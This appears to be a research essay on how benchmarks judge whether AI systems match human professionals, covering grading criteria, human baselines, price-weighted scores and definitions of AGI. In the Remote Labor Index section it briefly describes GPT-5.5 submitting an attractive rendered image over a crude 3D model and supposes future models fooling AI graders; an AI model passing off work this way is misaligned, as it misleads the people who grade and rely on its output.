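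The best system, which used GPT-5.5, earned full marks on 24.0% of the tasks. Its average score was 64.7% on the easiest group of tasks, 36.0% on the middle group and 11.2% on the hardest. The headline was also out of date when it appeared on July 19. Four days earlier, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol fully passed 30.6% of the tasks and averaged 53.6 out of 100. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first on a revised set of 122 tasks, with a pass rate of 45.9% and an average score of 77.4%.

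The AI may still have been "far from human level", but its pass rate alone doesn't show that. Sun and colleagues' main results include no scores for people, and a professional attempting someone else's project might also fall short of full marks.

### Whether a client would accept the work

The Remote Labor Index replaces the list of requirements with one question about the whole deliverable. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. It contains 240 projects that freelancers completed through the website Upwork, including animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200.

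Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it satisfies the client's brief at least as well, so that a "reasonable client" would accept it. This combines two standards, matching the freelancer's work and being acceptable to a client. Work can meet the second without meeting the first, since a client who paid $200 for a logo might happily accept a slightly worse one for $2.

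When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These are the highest scores on the leaderboard, which does not yet include newer models such as Opus 5.5. These three models had more help than the earlier ones, including bigger budgets and a second AI agent that criticized drafts, so the increase is not entirely due to better models.

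Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. Chance alone could produce a figure that high, because nearly all the early work failed. If two evaluators each accepted 2.5% of projects at random, they would agree on about 95% of projects. The figure is therefore good evidence that evaluators recognize hopeless work, but little evidence of how often they agree on work that is nearly good enough. Agreement on nearly acceptable work will matter more as the models improve.

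The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI grader. It adjusted the grader to match people's verdicts on four earlier systems, then used it on newer models. The grader accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%, but it ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude. A grader has to open the 3D model to catch this. The same problem could affect rubrics, because next year's models may more easily fool an AI grader that is accurate on today's work.

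In a software project, the closest equivalent of the client is the maintainers, who decide which changes go into the code. Programming benchmarks usually count a change as successful if it passes automated tests. A maintainer may still reject it because it duplicates something already in the project, ignores the project's conventions, or will confuse the next person who edits it. The tests don't measure these qualities, so they are criterion deficient.

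Some newer programming benchmarks try to include them. FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, requires a model to solve difficult problems while meeting the standards of code that companies run. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* reports that Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode's hardest part, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%. These scores don't distinguish working code with bad style from code that doesn't work. To do that, researchers would have to show maintainers only code that passes the tests and ask whether they would accept it. Maintainers would probably disagree. Snorkel AI lists a benchmark that measures a "tasteful solve rate", which may depend on whose taste is used.

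### How one model can score 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 is no longer one of the best models, but it has results on most of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What counts as success | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | An expert finds the work at least as good as a professional's | 84.9% |
| APEX-Agents | The work meets every criterion | 38.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam | The work gets full marks | 24.0% |
| Remote Labor Index | Most evaluators think a client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's | 6.3% |
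| FrontierCode, hardest part | The code works and meets production standards | 5.7% |

All of these figures can be correct. On GDPval, a model only has to match one professional's deliverable, which may have faults. On APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam, it has to satisfy every requirement, and even a professional's deliverable that won on GDPval might fail some of them.

That does not explain the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, because both compare the AI's work with a professional's. The main difference is probably the kind of work. GDPval consists largely of reports, spreadsheets and slides, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects involve video, sound or 3D models. An AI can evidently be good at one kind without being good at the other. The evaluators of the freelance projects may also have been stricter, because they had clients in mind.

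Test makers also choose tasks partly because AI fails them. The professionals who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks tried them on leading models and adjusted the tasks in response. Sun and colleagues' hardest group consists of tasks on which most agents never succeed, so near-zero pass rates are expected there. This is a reasonable way to keep a test useful for more than a few months, but AI's scores will tend to be lower than they would be on a fair sample of the job.

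### Price as the judge

Money can put different kinds of work on one scale, as in Brogden and Taylor's proposed dollar criterion for workers. In SWE-Lancer, Miserendino, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether AI models could earn $1 million from freelance software engineering. Finley and colleagues describe the benchmark as valuing each task at its real payout. The Remote Labor Index likewise reports the total price of the projects an agent completes successfully. A model that fixed ten small bugs at $100 each but couldn't build a $4,000 feature would succeed on 91% of the tasks and earn 20% of the money.

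The argument for weighting tasks by price is that clients have already decided how much each task matters, so the benchmark's staff don't have to. The clients were spending their own money, which gave them good reason to think about it. Price also fits definitions of human-level AI that refer to "economically valuable work". Two clients can want different things from a logo, and each still knows what it was worth to them. Price therefore avoids the disagreement about standards that panels of graders run into, because each client's standard applies only to that client's project.

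But clients make mistakes, especially when they hire professionals to do work they can't do themselves. Anna might gladly have paid for the advice that left out her deadline, and discovered the problem only when a sale fell through and she lost the tax break. A fund's client could accept reports that overstate a holding by $25.7 million. Acceptance is a better test of a logo, which the client can judge by looking at it, than of an audit.

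Prices also reflect things besides the quality or usefulness of the work. A famous architect can charge more than an unknown one for the same drawing. A plumber can charge double for the same repair during a freeze. A rich client will often pay more than a poor one for work that both need equally. These differences matter less for ranking AI systems on the same set of projects, but they determine which projects dominate the total dollar value. On the Remote Labor Index, the average project cost $633 and the median $200, so a fairly small number of expensive projects account for much of that value.

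Some benchmarks estimate prices instead of observing them. *JobBench* (2026) describes $OneMillion-Bench, which values each of 400 tasks by multiplying the hours a senior expert would need by the market wage. This measures what the work would cost to produce, which may be far from what a client would pay. If a task takes twice as long because the procedure is clumsy, its estimated value doubles. JobBench chooses occupations partly by how much workers want to hand their tasks to AI, on the grounds that economic value should not be the only guide. The two benchmarks could therefore test different work even if they put the same price on every task.

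Prices will also change as AI improves. If AI systems can prepare tax returns for almost nothing, competition will push down what accountants can charge. A benchmark that used the new prices would then give almost no credit for a correct return, even though clients would need it to be correct just as much as before.

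## Which people the AI is compared with

GDPval compares an AI model with the professional who wrote the task, and the Remote Labor Index compares it with the freelancer who got the contract. A rubric score such as 82% doesn't compare the AI with anyone. Claiming that a system works at human level requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of particular people on the same tasks.

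Many benchmarks don't compare the AI with people. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Just over half reported no human baseline, and another 28% gave a human score without saying how many people took part. Only about one in five gave the number of people.

### How test makers find good professionals

A company that wants to compare its AI with good accountants first needs a criterion of success to identify them. Because people don't agree on one, the company can't just test a large group of accountants and pick the best. It usually goes by credentials instead, each of which measures something slightly different.

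Years of experience show how long someone has had the chance to learn and that employers kept them on, but not how much they learned. A licence shows only that someone was once fit to start the job, and a promotion reflects one supervisor's opinion.

In scientific benchmarks, the people AI is compared with often have degrees. *SciPredict* (2026) tests whether AI can predict the results of experiments, and 74% of the people in its human baseline had doctorates. The researchers also matched each person's field to the questions, so a chemist's poor guesses about biology wouldn't count as an expert's. But a doctorate is evidence of training in research, and predicting results is only one part of research.

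Other test makers rely on past employers. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of judgement in designing experiments, describes its 24 experts as having recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. These employers are selective, so the test makers are relying on their hiring criteria without knowing exactly what those were.

Asking professionals to name the best people in their field has a similar problem. In *Expert Status and Performance*, life scientists rated their own expertise and one another's. The two sets of ratings correlated closely, at 0.85, but were a poor guide to who answered factual questions accurately. Larrick and Feiler warn in *Expertise in Decision Making* that someone with a fine reputation can reason consistently and eloquently without performing well, and give the example of an astrologer.

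The alternative is to choose people by performance, as Shanteau, Weiss and colleagues (2002) proposed in *Performance-based assessment of expertise*. A benchmark team could give applicants a short trial and recruit those who do best. But if the trial resembles the benchmark, "expert" will mean someone who is good at that kind of test, and the baseline will be higher than most working professionals could reach.

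Test makers also have to decide which of the experts' results to use. In *TasteVal*, at least two experts attempt each task, and the best attempt is the expert baseline. If an AI system performed like one more expert from the same group, it would beat the better of two experts only a third of the time, and the best of three only a quarter of the time. The best attempt is a reasonable standard for a claim about the best experts, but a system that falls short of it may still match a typical expert.

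### Twelve accountants and four sets of books

On October 1, 2026, Mercor published a study that gave licensed professionals and AI models the same tasks. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, reports that Mercor hired 12 certified public accountants with an average of about five and a half years' experience. They worked on four tasks about closing a company's books at the end of the month, simplified from tasks in Mercor's APEX-Accounting benchmark. For each one, an accountant had to search the company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

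| | Accountants without AI | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | About 37% | 100% |
| Range of scores | 0% to about 90% | 100% on all 20 attempts |
| Time per attempt | Mostly 30 to 180 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
| Cost per requirement met | $10.35 | $0.21 |

The cost comparison uses the median wage of American accountants and counts only the requirements they met, so their low scores make them look more expensive. If they had met every requirement in the same time, each requirement would have cost about $3.80, which is still 18 times Claude's cost.

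OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average score in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%. Mercor designed the study to measure how much AI helps accountants, but accountants could not improve on the models' perfect scores.

Barton writes that the results don't mean accountants are replaceable, and gives several reasons. The task writers originally set out to defeat AI models, so they added requirements that were realistic but hard to spot. The requirements built on one another, and overlooking a single number could lose most of the score. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company from previous months, which made the tasks harder than the same work in an office. And the study didn't test communicating with clients or working out which questions to ask them.

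Tasks designed to defeat AI favour people only as long as people can still do them. An author who keeps adding hidden requirements until a model fails may end up with a task that most people fail too, and the next model may be much better at finding the requirements. Barton says that some tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build, and that one person couldn't complete them without similar time and help. Current models are also at their best when searching files and following detailed instructions. The study is therefore strong evidence that AI is better than these accountants at careful work on a well-defined problem, but it provides little evidence about the rest of their job.

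Mercor sells evaluation work, and its *APEX Benchmarks* page invites companies to work with it. A result showing that models have mastered one set of tasks also gives companies a reason to buy harder ones. Mercor's commercial interest is a reason to look closely at how it describes the comparison, but not to think the scores are wrong, and Barton is frank about the study's limits.

### Same scores, different headlines

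The title of Mercor's article calls the participants junior accountants. Another firm might well call a licensed accountant with five and a half years' experience mid-level, and OpenAI required only four years' experience of the experts who graded GDPval. The label affects how surprising the result is, because the task authors had expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level accountant 55%. The participants did slightly better than expected if they were junior, but much worse if they were mid-level, which would raise the question of whether the tasks were unclear or the conditions unfair.

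GPT-5's score of about 69% shows how much a headline can depend on the choice of people.

| Comparison | Score | Result for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior accountant, as the task authors expected | 30% | Far ahead |
| Average of the 12 accountants | About 37% | Far ahead |
| Mid-level accountant, as the task authors expected | 55% | Ahead |
| Best attempt by any of the accountants | About 90% | Behind |
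| The task authors' own answers | 100% | Behind |

It would have been true to say of GPT-5 both that it beat accountants and that it still trailed the best ones. The choice of comparison group matters less for Claude Opus 5, which scored at least as well as everyone in the table, but it still changes the size of the lead. That lead would be 63 points over the people Mercor actually tested, and 45 points over the task authors' estimate for a mid-level accountant. Because the task authors' answers define a perfect score, no system could have shown on this test that it was better than they were.

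Two months earlier, Mercor had used a different comparison for the full APEX-Accounting benchmark. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria on average. Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* that the best models complete "just over half of the work that a professional would". The comparison is with a professional who meets every criterion. The real people closest to that description are those who wrote and solved the tasks. They had a median of 11 years' experience, and more than half had worked at one of the four largest accounting firms.

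In July AI did about half of what a professional would, and in October it did far better than licensed accountants. The October tasks were simpler and some of the models were different, but much of the difference comes from the people AI was compared with. A professional who helped write the criteria will meet them all, while accountants who saw the tasks for the first time scored about 37% even on the simplified versions.

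### The conditions people work under

The same people can also produce very different baselines. Kang and colleagues had 100 people answer questions about images online under several conditions. When participants saw the image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, they got 67% right. When they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, they got 81% right. Thirteen of 20 AI models beat people under the first condition, but only six did under the second. Most published baselines don't mention such details.

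Accountants work with deadlines, software and colleagues. Researchers give two pieces of advice about such working conditions in tests, and the two can conflict. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind recommend testing people and AI under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo argues that people should be allowed the tools they normally use, including AI. Because people write with spell checkers and look things up online, he says, a test without such tools measures an unrealistic situation.

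The right comparison depends on the claim. Mercor's comparison with accountants working without AI suits the question of whether AI can do alone what accountants used to do alone. An employer deciding whether to keep an accountant would want to compare AI alone with an accountant who uses AI. *TasteVal* gave its experts limited AI help. They had the same computing budget as the AI systems and the same AI model to write their code, but they had to design the experiments and interpret the results themselves. This keeps slow programming from lowering a human baseline that is meant to measure judgement.

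### Comparing AI with everyone

Some researchers would rather compare AI with a whole population than with a group of experts, partly because "expert" scores vary so much. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, collected published human results to place people and AI models on one scale. For GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it found that two groups of experts with roughly doctoral training had scored 81.2% and 69.7%. A model that scored 75% would be worse than the first group but better than the second.

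When the group combined the results from all its benchmarks, average people ranked above experts. Average people had mostly taken tests of common sense, on which AI models historically did poorly, while experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. The method rated tests as harder when AI models did worse on them, so average people ranked too high. The ranking looked sensible only after the group restricted it to technical and scientific tests, and even then most categories of people had results on just two to four benchmarks.

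Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tests to AI systems and to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. An AI system's result in each of ten areas, such as memory or reasoning, would be the percentage of these adults it outperforms. This avoids having to decide who is an expert and makes the baseline easier to interpret, since "better than 80% of adults with a secondary education" has a definite meaning.

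Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, go further and use the whole world's population. They have 18 scales for different demands that a task can make, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science. The level of a question depends on the share of people, *p*, who would answer it correctly:

level = −log₁₀(*p*)

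A question is at level 1 if one person in ten would succeed at it, level 2 if one in a hundred would, and so on up to level 5, for one in 100,000. An AI system that can handle level 3 questions in logical reasoning is doing what one person in a thousand can do.

Nobody can test a random sample of humanity on every question, so Romero and colleagues estimate how people would do, starting with published results from school and reasoning tests. These include PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. One PISA question gives a formula relating the length of a man's steps to how many he takes per minute, and asks for his walking speed. In the PISA sample, 19% of the students got it right. The researchers describe the question and the students to a language model and ask it what share of all people would get it right, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and other differences. If the model's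 estimate were 8%, the question would be at level 1.1.

To check these estimates, they gave language models the results of one subgroup and had them predict the results of everyone who took the test. The predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of reasoning puzzles, and by 12 to 16 points on an international test of school mathematics and science. Assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup gave an error of about 13 points on the international test, and only two of the five models did better than that. The predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with actual results in a group of mostly Western countries that included the United States and England, but close to zero in a group that included Singapore, Finland and Egypt. There is no direct check on the last step, which goes from the people who took a test to the whole world.

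The levels also aren't comparable across scales. Romero and colleagues estimate that going up one level divides the share of people who succeed by 32 on the scale for volume of work, but only by 1.6 on the scale for comprehension. They suggest adjusting each scale separately, so that the same share of people succeed at a given level on every scale.

Even a perfectly adjusted scale would be too coarse for judging professionals. Suppose one person in 200 is an accountant, and nobody else can answer questions about closing a company's books. A question that every accountant can answer is then at level 2.3, and one that only the better half can answer is at level 2.6. The difference between a poor accountant and a good one, which is what an employer wants to know, takes up very little of the scale, because most of it measures the difference between accountants and everyone else.

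### When people reject the answer key

A human baseline also assumes that the people who score badly are wrong. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, using nine benchmarks that have a single correct answer for each question. They took 30 questions from each benchmark and had 117 people rate the possible answers from 0 to 100. On average, people's responses agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time.

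Agreement ranged from 88% for simple ethical questions to 45% for judging whether a remark is supportive, where random guessing would get 50%. For example, the benchmark labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average. People were often confident in such middling ratings, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain their disagreement with the official answer.

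Ying and colleagues chose benchmarks about subjective matters, such as morality, humour and social situations. On benchmarks like these, an AI system that responded exactly as people do would score about 70%. A system that scored 95% would look superhuman, but it might only have learned the preferences of whoever wrote the labels. People would probably agree much more about a tax total.

The same thing can happen with rubrics for professional work. An accountant who leaves a warning out of a letter may have forgotten it or decided that this client didn't need it. A low human score could therefore reflect either mistakes or a different standard. A benchmark team could find out which by asking other professionals, who haven't seen the rubric, whether they would accept the rejected answers. Mercor's month-end tasks require specific numbers, so most of the marks lost there are probably due to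 mistakes.

### How many people to test and what to report

The most detailed advice on reporting human baselines comes from a standard for tests of whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, though most of it would apply equally well to tests of accounting. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) say each report should give the number of people tested, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, the uncertainty in their scores and any differences between their test and the AI's. It should also say how much time people had, which tools they could use and how the researchers motivated them, because people who don't try hard produce a baseline that is too easy to beat. A report with no human baseline should explain why. McCaslin and colleagues also object to using the word "expert" without further detail, because it leaves too much room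 for interpretation.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend choosing the sample size with a power calculation, which estimates how much data researchers need to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a more general guide to reporting AI evaluations, also calls for a power calculation or some other justification. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives an example based on an earlier study in which people working alone got 80.6% of answers right, AI alone got 87.7%, and people and AI together got 89.3%. A sample of 250 questions was enough for a 90% chance of detecting the difference between people and AI, but detecting the much smaller advantage of the combination over AI alone took 1,500.

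Those are numbers of questions, and adding questions doesn't make up for testing too few people. A thousand questions would show very precisely how good 12 particular accountants are, but not how good accountants are in general. Suppose accountants' average scores on Mercor's tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 12 accountants, the margin of error on an average of 37% is about 13 points, so the average for all similar accountants could plausibly be from 24% to 50%. That is precise enough to show that a system scoring 100% is ahead, but not whether accountants like these really do better than the 30% that the task authors expected of juniors.

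Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 60 accountants. They would also have to come from more than one firm, because a sample from a single firm would give a precise estimate only for that firm's accountants. For this reason, McCaslin and colleagues want researchers to disclose it if, for example, all their experts belong to a single research group.

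## What a benchmark score allows one to say about human-level AI

Someone who doubts that a benchmark could ever show human-level AI can turn the criterion problem into a short argument:

1. An AI system is at human level if it succeeds in most professions at least as well as the people who work in them.
2. Nobody can show that a system succeeds in a profession without a criterion of success that people agree on.
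3. Many professions have no such criterion.
4. So benchmarks of professional work cannot show that an AI system is at human level.

As it stands, the argument has a gap between "many" and "most". If 30% of professions had no agreed criterion, a system could still match people in most professions by matching them in 72% of the others. The conclusion follows only if at least half of all professions lack a criterion. Nobody has counted, but so few fields have an accepted score that a sceptic could reasonably claim this. The argument then depends on whether success really needs an agreed criterion, and on what kind of disagreement professions have. (The job-based definition in the first premise is also optional, and several researchers have proposed others.)

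### Employers judge people by imperfect standards too

Firms hire, promote and dismiss accountants without agreeing on what a good accountant is. If imperfect criteria are good enough for judging people, it seems unfair to demand better ones for judging AI.

Imperfect criteria are useful. If two supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.65, and their differences are random errors, one supervisor's ratings should correlate at about 0.81 (the square root of 0.65) with the average of a very large panel. A firm that has to promote one of two accountants and picks the higher-rated one would then choose the one the panel prefers about 80% of the time, so it should use the ratings even though they are sometimes wrong.

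But a firm can correct a bad hire after a few months, and it can usually assume that an accountant who passed the exams can also take a phone call and remember last week's meeting. A headline claiming that AI matches accountants can't be corrected in the same way, and readers cannot assume that an AI system that passed the exams has these other abilities. The comparison with hiring is therefore a good reason for a firm to try an AI system on the basis of the same sort of evidence it would accept from an applicant, but a weaker reason to claim before the trial that the system matches accountants.

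Some of the disagreement between raters also disappears with averaging. The same supervisor's ratings on two occasions correlated at 0.81, and the newer estimate for two different supervisors is 0.65. Taken at face value, these figures mean that supervisors share 65% of the variance in their ratings, another 16% comes from lasting differences between them, and 19% comes from each supervisor's own inconsistency. Averaging over more raters would remove the 19%, which is a little over half of the variance they do not share. The division is rough, because the two figures come from different studies and supervisors may remember their earlier ratings. Still, it suggests that only about half of the disagreement between supervisors is evidence that they have different standards.

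Naming the criterion in a claim also avoids the need for consensus on what counts as success. People who disagree about what makes a good car can still agree that one car is faster than another. Similarly, people can accept that Claude Opus 5 met more of Mercor's requirements than 12 licensed accountants did without agreeing on what good accounting is.

A company that names its criterion can still mislead by choosing it after seeing the results. Suppose there are ten reasonable criteria for a job, and a model that is no better than people has an even chance of beating them on each. If the criteria are independent, the chance that the model wins on at least one is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. Real criteria overlap, which lowers the figure, but the model would still usually win on at least one. The company can avoid this by publishing its criterion before the test or by reporting all ten results.

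### When the weights do not matter

Two firms that disagree about weights sometimes still agree about who is better. Suppose an AI system competes with accountants A and B, each of whom scored higher than the other under different weights.

| | Accuracy | Speed | Client relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Accountant A | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountant B | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The AI system is at least as good as A on every criterion and better on speed and client relations. It is also at least as good as B on every criterion and better on accuracy. So a firm that prefers A to B and a firm that prefers B to A should both rank the AI first, as long as they give each criterion some weight.

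In general, if the AI scores *x*ᵢ on criterion *i*, the person scores *y*ᵢ, and the criterion has weight *w*ᵢ, the difference between their totals is

Σ *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)

If no *x*ᵢ is lower than *y*ᵢ, no term in the sum is negative. If the AI also scores higher on at least one criterion with a positive weight, the total is positive whatever the other weights are.

Psychologists largely agree on the dimensions of job performance but disagree about how to weight them. That disagreement would not matter if an AI system were at least as good as people on every dimension and better on one. This is the best reply to the sceptic, because it relies only on agreement that already exists.

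But the reply depends on three conditions, none of them easy to meet. One is that people agree on which direction is better. Some employers want initiative and others want strict adherence to procedure, so a system that shows more initiative is better for some employers and worse for others.

The AI must also beat particular people, not only their average. The average of A and B is 7.5 for accuracy and 6 for each of the other two criteria. A system that scores 8 for accuracy and 7 for each of the others is above that average on all three, but a firm that gives accuracy 90% of the weight would still prefer A, whose weighted score is 8.55 compared with the system's 7.9.

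Finally, the list of criteria must be complete. Suppose the firm forgot to measure whether an accountant notices that a client is hiding something, and that A would score 8 on this and the AI 2. If the firm weights the original three criteria at 60/20/20, the result depends on how much weight it gives the new one.

| Weight of noticing hidden problems | AI system | Accountant A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.4 | 7.2 |
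| 10% | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| 16.7% | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 25% | 6.8 | 7.4 |

A single missing criterion can therefore reverse a result that seemed to hold under any weights. Here it needs only a sixth of the total weight, so it does not have to be the most important part of the job.

The calculation also works for a criterion that nobody has measured. If the AI leads by *L* on the measured criteria and trails by *G* on the missing one, it stays ahead as long as the missing criterion has less than *L*/(*L* + *G*) of the weight. In the example, *L* is 1.2, and *G* can't be more than 10 on a ten-point scale. Even in the worst case, then, the AI would stay ahead of A if everything left out of the test deserved less than about 11% of the weight. Benchmark makers could publish this figure, and readers could decide whether what is missing deserves more weight than that.

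The more criteria there are, the harder it is for a system to match people on all of them. If a system had a 90% chance of at least matching people on each criterion, independently, it would match them on all three criteria 73% of the time, but on all eight of Campbell's dimensions only 43% of the time. In Mercor's accounting study, Claude beat the accountants on score, speed and cost, so its overall lead on those three doesn't depend on how they are weighted. A sceptic can still reasonably object that the study did not cover training junior staff, helping colleagues or advising clients.

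### Four claims and what each one needs

"AI matches professionals" can mean any of four claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one above it. Most arguments about whether AI matches professionals would be shorter if people said which claim they meant.

| Claim | What it needs | An accurate wording |
|---|---|---|
| Better on these tasks by this standard | A stated criterion, reliable grading, and a description of the people | "On four simplified month-end tasks, Claude Opus 5 met every requirement. Twelve licensed accountants without AI averaged about 37%." |
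| Better at this activity | Tasks that represent the whole activity, in the settings where people do it | "On month-end work sampled from 50 companies, the system made fewer errors than accountants with five years' experience." |
| Able to do this job | Acceptable results in every essential part of the job, over months | "For six months the system did all the work of a staff accountant at 20 firms, and 17 of them kept it on." |
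| Human-level in general | Evidence of that kind for a fair sample of jobs, and a way of counting "most" | "By their employers' standards, the system did at least as well as the median worker in 30 of 40 randomly chosen occupations." |

Only the first wording describes real results. The others show what someone could write with better evidence.

Whether scores on tasks support a claim about a whole activity depends mainly on how the tasks were chosen. Four tasks designed to defeat AI are not a representative sample of month-end accounting work, even if they are harder than average.

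To judge whether a model can do a whole job rather than a single activity, an employer needs to know how bad its worst work is, which a win rate doesn't show. If about 3% of GPT-5's losses in GDPval were catastrophic, and it lost about 61% of comparisons, then nearly 2% of all its work was catastrophic. The tasks took professionals about a day each, so a worker with GPT-5's record would produce catastrophic work roughly every 11 weeks. GPT-5 is an old model, and an employer would want the same figure for human professionals before drawing a conclusion.

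Researchers could assess a claim about human-level AI in general by testing a random sample of occupations, much as pollsters interview a sample of voters. Goldfeder and colleagues reject OpenAI's definition as impossible to assess because the set of tasks keeps growing, but sampling removes the need to test every occupation. If a system succeeded in 30 of 40 occupations drawn at random, the 95% confidence interval for all occupations would run from about 60% to 86%, which is enough to say that it succeeds in most of them. Drawing occupations in proportion to how many people work in them would instead give an estimate of the share of workers in occupations where the system succeeds. Most of the effort would go into establishing success in each of the 40. Existing benchmarks don't support this kind of generalization because their makers have chosen occupations that are easy to test or well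 paid.

### Denials need a criterion too

The lack of consensus is an equal problem for people who confidently deny that AI has reached human level. Nobody can show that an AI system is a worse chief executive than a person without a standard for what makes a good one. A critic who dismisses a model's lead because the test left out an important part of the job is claiming that the model does that part badly and that the part deserves enough weight to matter. Pointing out that the test is incomplete doesn't establish either claim. In the example of the hidden problems, the critic would need to show a six-point gap and a weight of more than a sixth.

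To show that a system can do a job, a researcher has to consider every essential part of it. Showing that it cannot is easier, because one failure is enough if people agree that the part is essential. A system that cannot keep a client's data confidential is unfit to be an accountant, however people weigh the other parts of the job. Epoch AI found that it would have sent back the models' work on every task, which is strong evidence that the models could not do the jobs tested, at least as they exist at Epoch.

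Critics who fault an AI system for missing a requirement should also check whether people meet it. Mercor's accountants, who are presumably still employed, missed most of the requirements in its month-end tasks. If an AI system had scored the same 37%, many readers would have taken it as proof that AI was far from replacing accountants.

Both those who claim that AI has reached human level and those who deny it can name the criterion they are using. For example, the statement "GPT-5.5 fully passed 24% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam" is accurate and gives a reader some reason to doubt the claim.

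### Definitions that leave out jobs

Defining human-level AI by general cognitive ability could avoid the problems of defining it by professions. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that an AGI should "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", as Goldfeder and colleagues quote them. Testing against such a definition produces a profile, with separate results for abilities such as memory and reasoning.

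Abilities are much easier to score than jobs, because someone either remembers a list of words or doesn't. A profile can also show that a system is strong in one ability and weak in another without anyone having to weight them. But whether the system has reached human level is a yes-or-no question. Unless it is ahead on every ability, somebody has to choose weights or a pass mark for each one, and psychologists who study work have not been able to agree on those. Ability profiles also don't directly measure job performance. A system could beat most adults at every ability test and still be a poor paralegal, so anyone interested in jobs would still have to study them.

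Goldfeder and colleagues also object to this definition because, they argue, human cognition is not really general. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who is brilliant by human standards but bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer program. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk replied that the human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. This dispute is about the word "general", so a system that matched educated adults across their abilities would be at human level even if humans turned out to be narrow specialists.

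In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold with levels. They rate a system separately on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. Fletcher and Khan think this usefully distinguishes a narrow system that beats everyone at one thing from a broader one, and treats AGI as a gradual progression instead of a single endpoint. They add that this approach leaves open which tasks should count and how to sample them.

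Goldfeder and colleagues go further and call it infeasible to combine breadth with high performance. They rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no single learning method is best for every problem. The objection is weak here because the theorem concerns all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn, while the problems people work on are a tiny and fairly orderly subset.

Morris and colleagues also want tasks that resemble real life, which creates a more serious difficulty. Performance in a real negotiation means much more than a score on an artificial puzzle, which may mean little outside the test. But the negotiation is harder to score, because negotiators will disagree about who did well. Levels describe progress better than a yes or no does, but the criterion problem then arises in choosing the tasks.

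Goldfeder and colleagues would drop AGI and measure how quickly a system learns. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do useful tasks that humans cannot. Researchers would not need a complete list of tasks in advance, because they could give a system new tasks and record how long it takes to learn them.

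Researchers can't tell whether a system has learned a task, such as preparing tax returns, without a standard for doing it well.

| | Practice returns needed for 80% accuracy | Practice returns needed for 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| System X | 10 | 200 |
| System Y | 30 | 60 |

System X learns faster than system Y if 80% is good enough, but Y learns faster if the standard is 95%. In work such as management, people disagree about much more than the pass mark, so they would also disagree about what the system was supposed to learn. Someone must also decide which tasks are "important".

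Speed of learning is also a poor measure of whether a system is useful now, which is what employers usually want to know. Fletcher and Khan report the AI researcher François Chollet's argument that developers can get a high score by using huge amounts of data, even if the system can't generalize. For a firm that needs its tax returns done, performance achieved this way is as good as any other until the tax rules change. Adaptability is therefore a good measure of how long a system will remain useful.

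Majumdar keeps the term AGI but makes it relative to a set of tasks, how often each occurs, a measure of performance, and a budget for resources such as time and computing power. In his view, a claim of AGI without these specifications is undefined rather than false. Two people could make opposite claims about the same system and both be right if they specified different measures.

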